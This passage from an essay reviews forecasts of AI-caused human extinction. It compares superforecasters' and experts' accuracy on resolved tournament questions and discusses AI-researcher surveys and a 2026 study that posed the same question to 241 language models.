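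One of the sceptics called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another thought the right policy would be the same whether there was a 1% or a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. Both used the size of the loss to judge how much the risk mattered, without raising their low estimates of its probability, as the reply to the critics recommends.

Karger takes the thousand-year answers as a sign that the two sides disagree largely about timing. That may be so, but those answers also cover outcomes milder than extinction, including a halving of the population and a large fall in well-being. As with the 1-in-X survey, two things changed at once, in this case the time horizon and the range of outcomes. A sceptic who expects AI to greatly reduce well-being by the year 2800 may still think it will never cause extinction.

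### The questions that have resolved

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those outcomes. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold that July. Across this result and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

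The superforecasters' doubts about AI progress explain only part of the gap, so the experts are not necessarily also nearer the truth about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, still a third of the experts' figure.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts' median forecasts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a rule that predicted no change. The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction,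 and found correlations close to zero for every long-term risk.

This means neither critics of the high estimates nor longtermists can claim the support of the best short-range forecasters. But the result is weak evidence that no connection exists. There were only 38 questions, many of them about rare events that didn't happen, so luck accounts for much of the difference between people's scores, and that would hide a modest correlation. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

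In the tournament, the participants who most accurately predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth by this measure, the median for AI was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Nobody yet knows whether this skill helps in forecasting events a century away.

### AI researchers and language models

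One of the largest surveys of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question is broader than the tournament's and has no end date. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of estimates ranging from 0% to 70%. Researchers who answer such surveys may be more worried than those who don't, and only 17% of those invited to a similar survey in 2022 replied.

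Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts on AI progress. One early result shows that even careful researchers can report a number as a probability when it isn't one. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who thinks that outcome is barely more likely than not. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report in December 2025.

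Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question in November 2026. He asked for a probability between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as needed, and ran every query five times. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the researchers surveyed in 2023 varied five times as much.

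This agreement gives someone who doubts the human estimates no further reason to believe them, because the 241 opinions are not independent. Language models learn from human writing, which includes the surveys and the published estimates, and developers then shape how the models respond. The explanations accompanying 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgment and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written.

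The average may also be biased upward, because people who take the risk seriously are more willing to publish a number. Yann LeCun has declined to give an exact number, saying only that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor advise against giving any number. If a model learned from the published figures, few of those figures would come from people like them.

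Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, produced higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The higher estimates might reflect better information about what AI can do, or they might reproduce the literature on AI risk more faithfully. Kauk leaves the first possibility open.

Language models could be more useful for testing the wording than for estimating the risk. Researchers could easily ask the same 241 models for odds instead of a probability, or first tell half of them that 10⁵² future lives depend on the outcome. A change in the answers would show how human writing connects large stakes with high probabilities, but researchers would still need to run the experiment on people to learn whether forecasters make the same connection.
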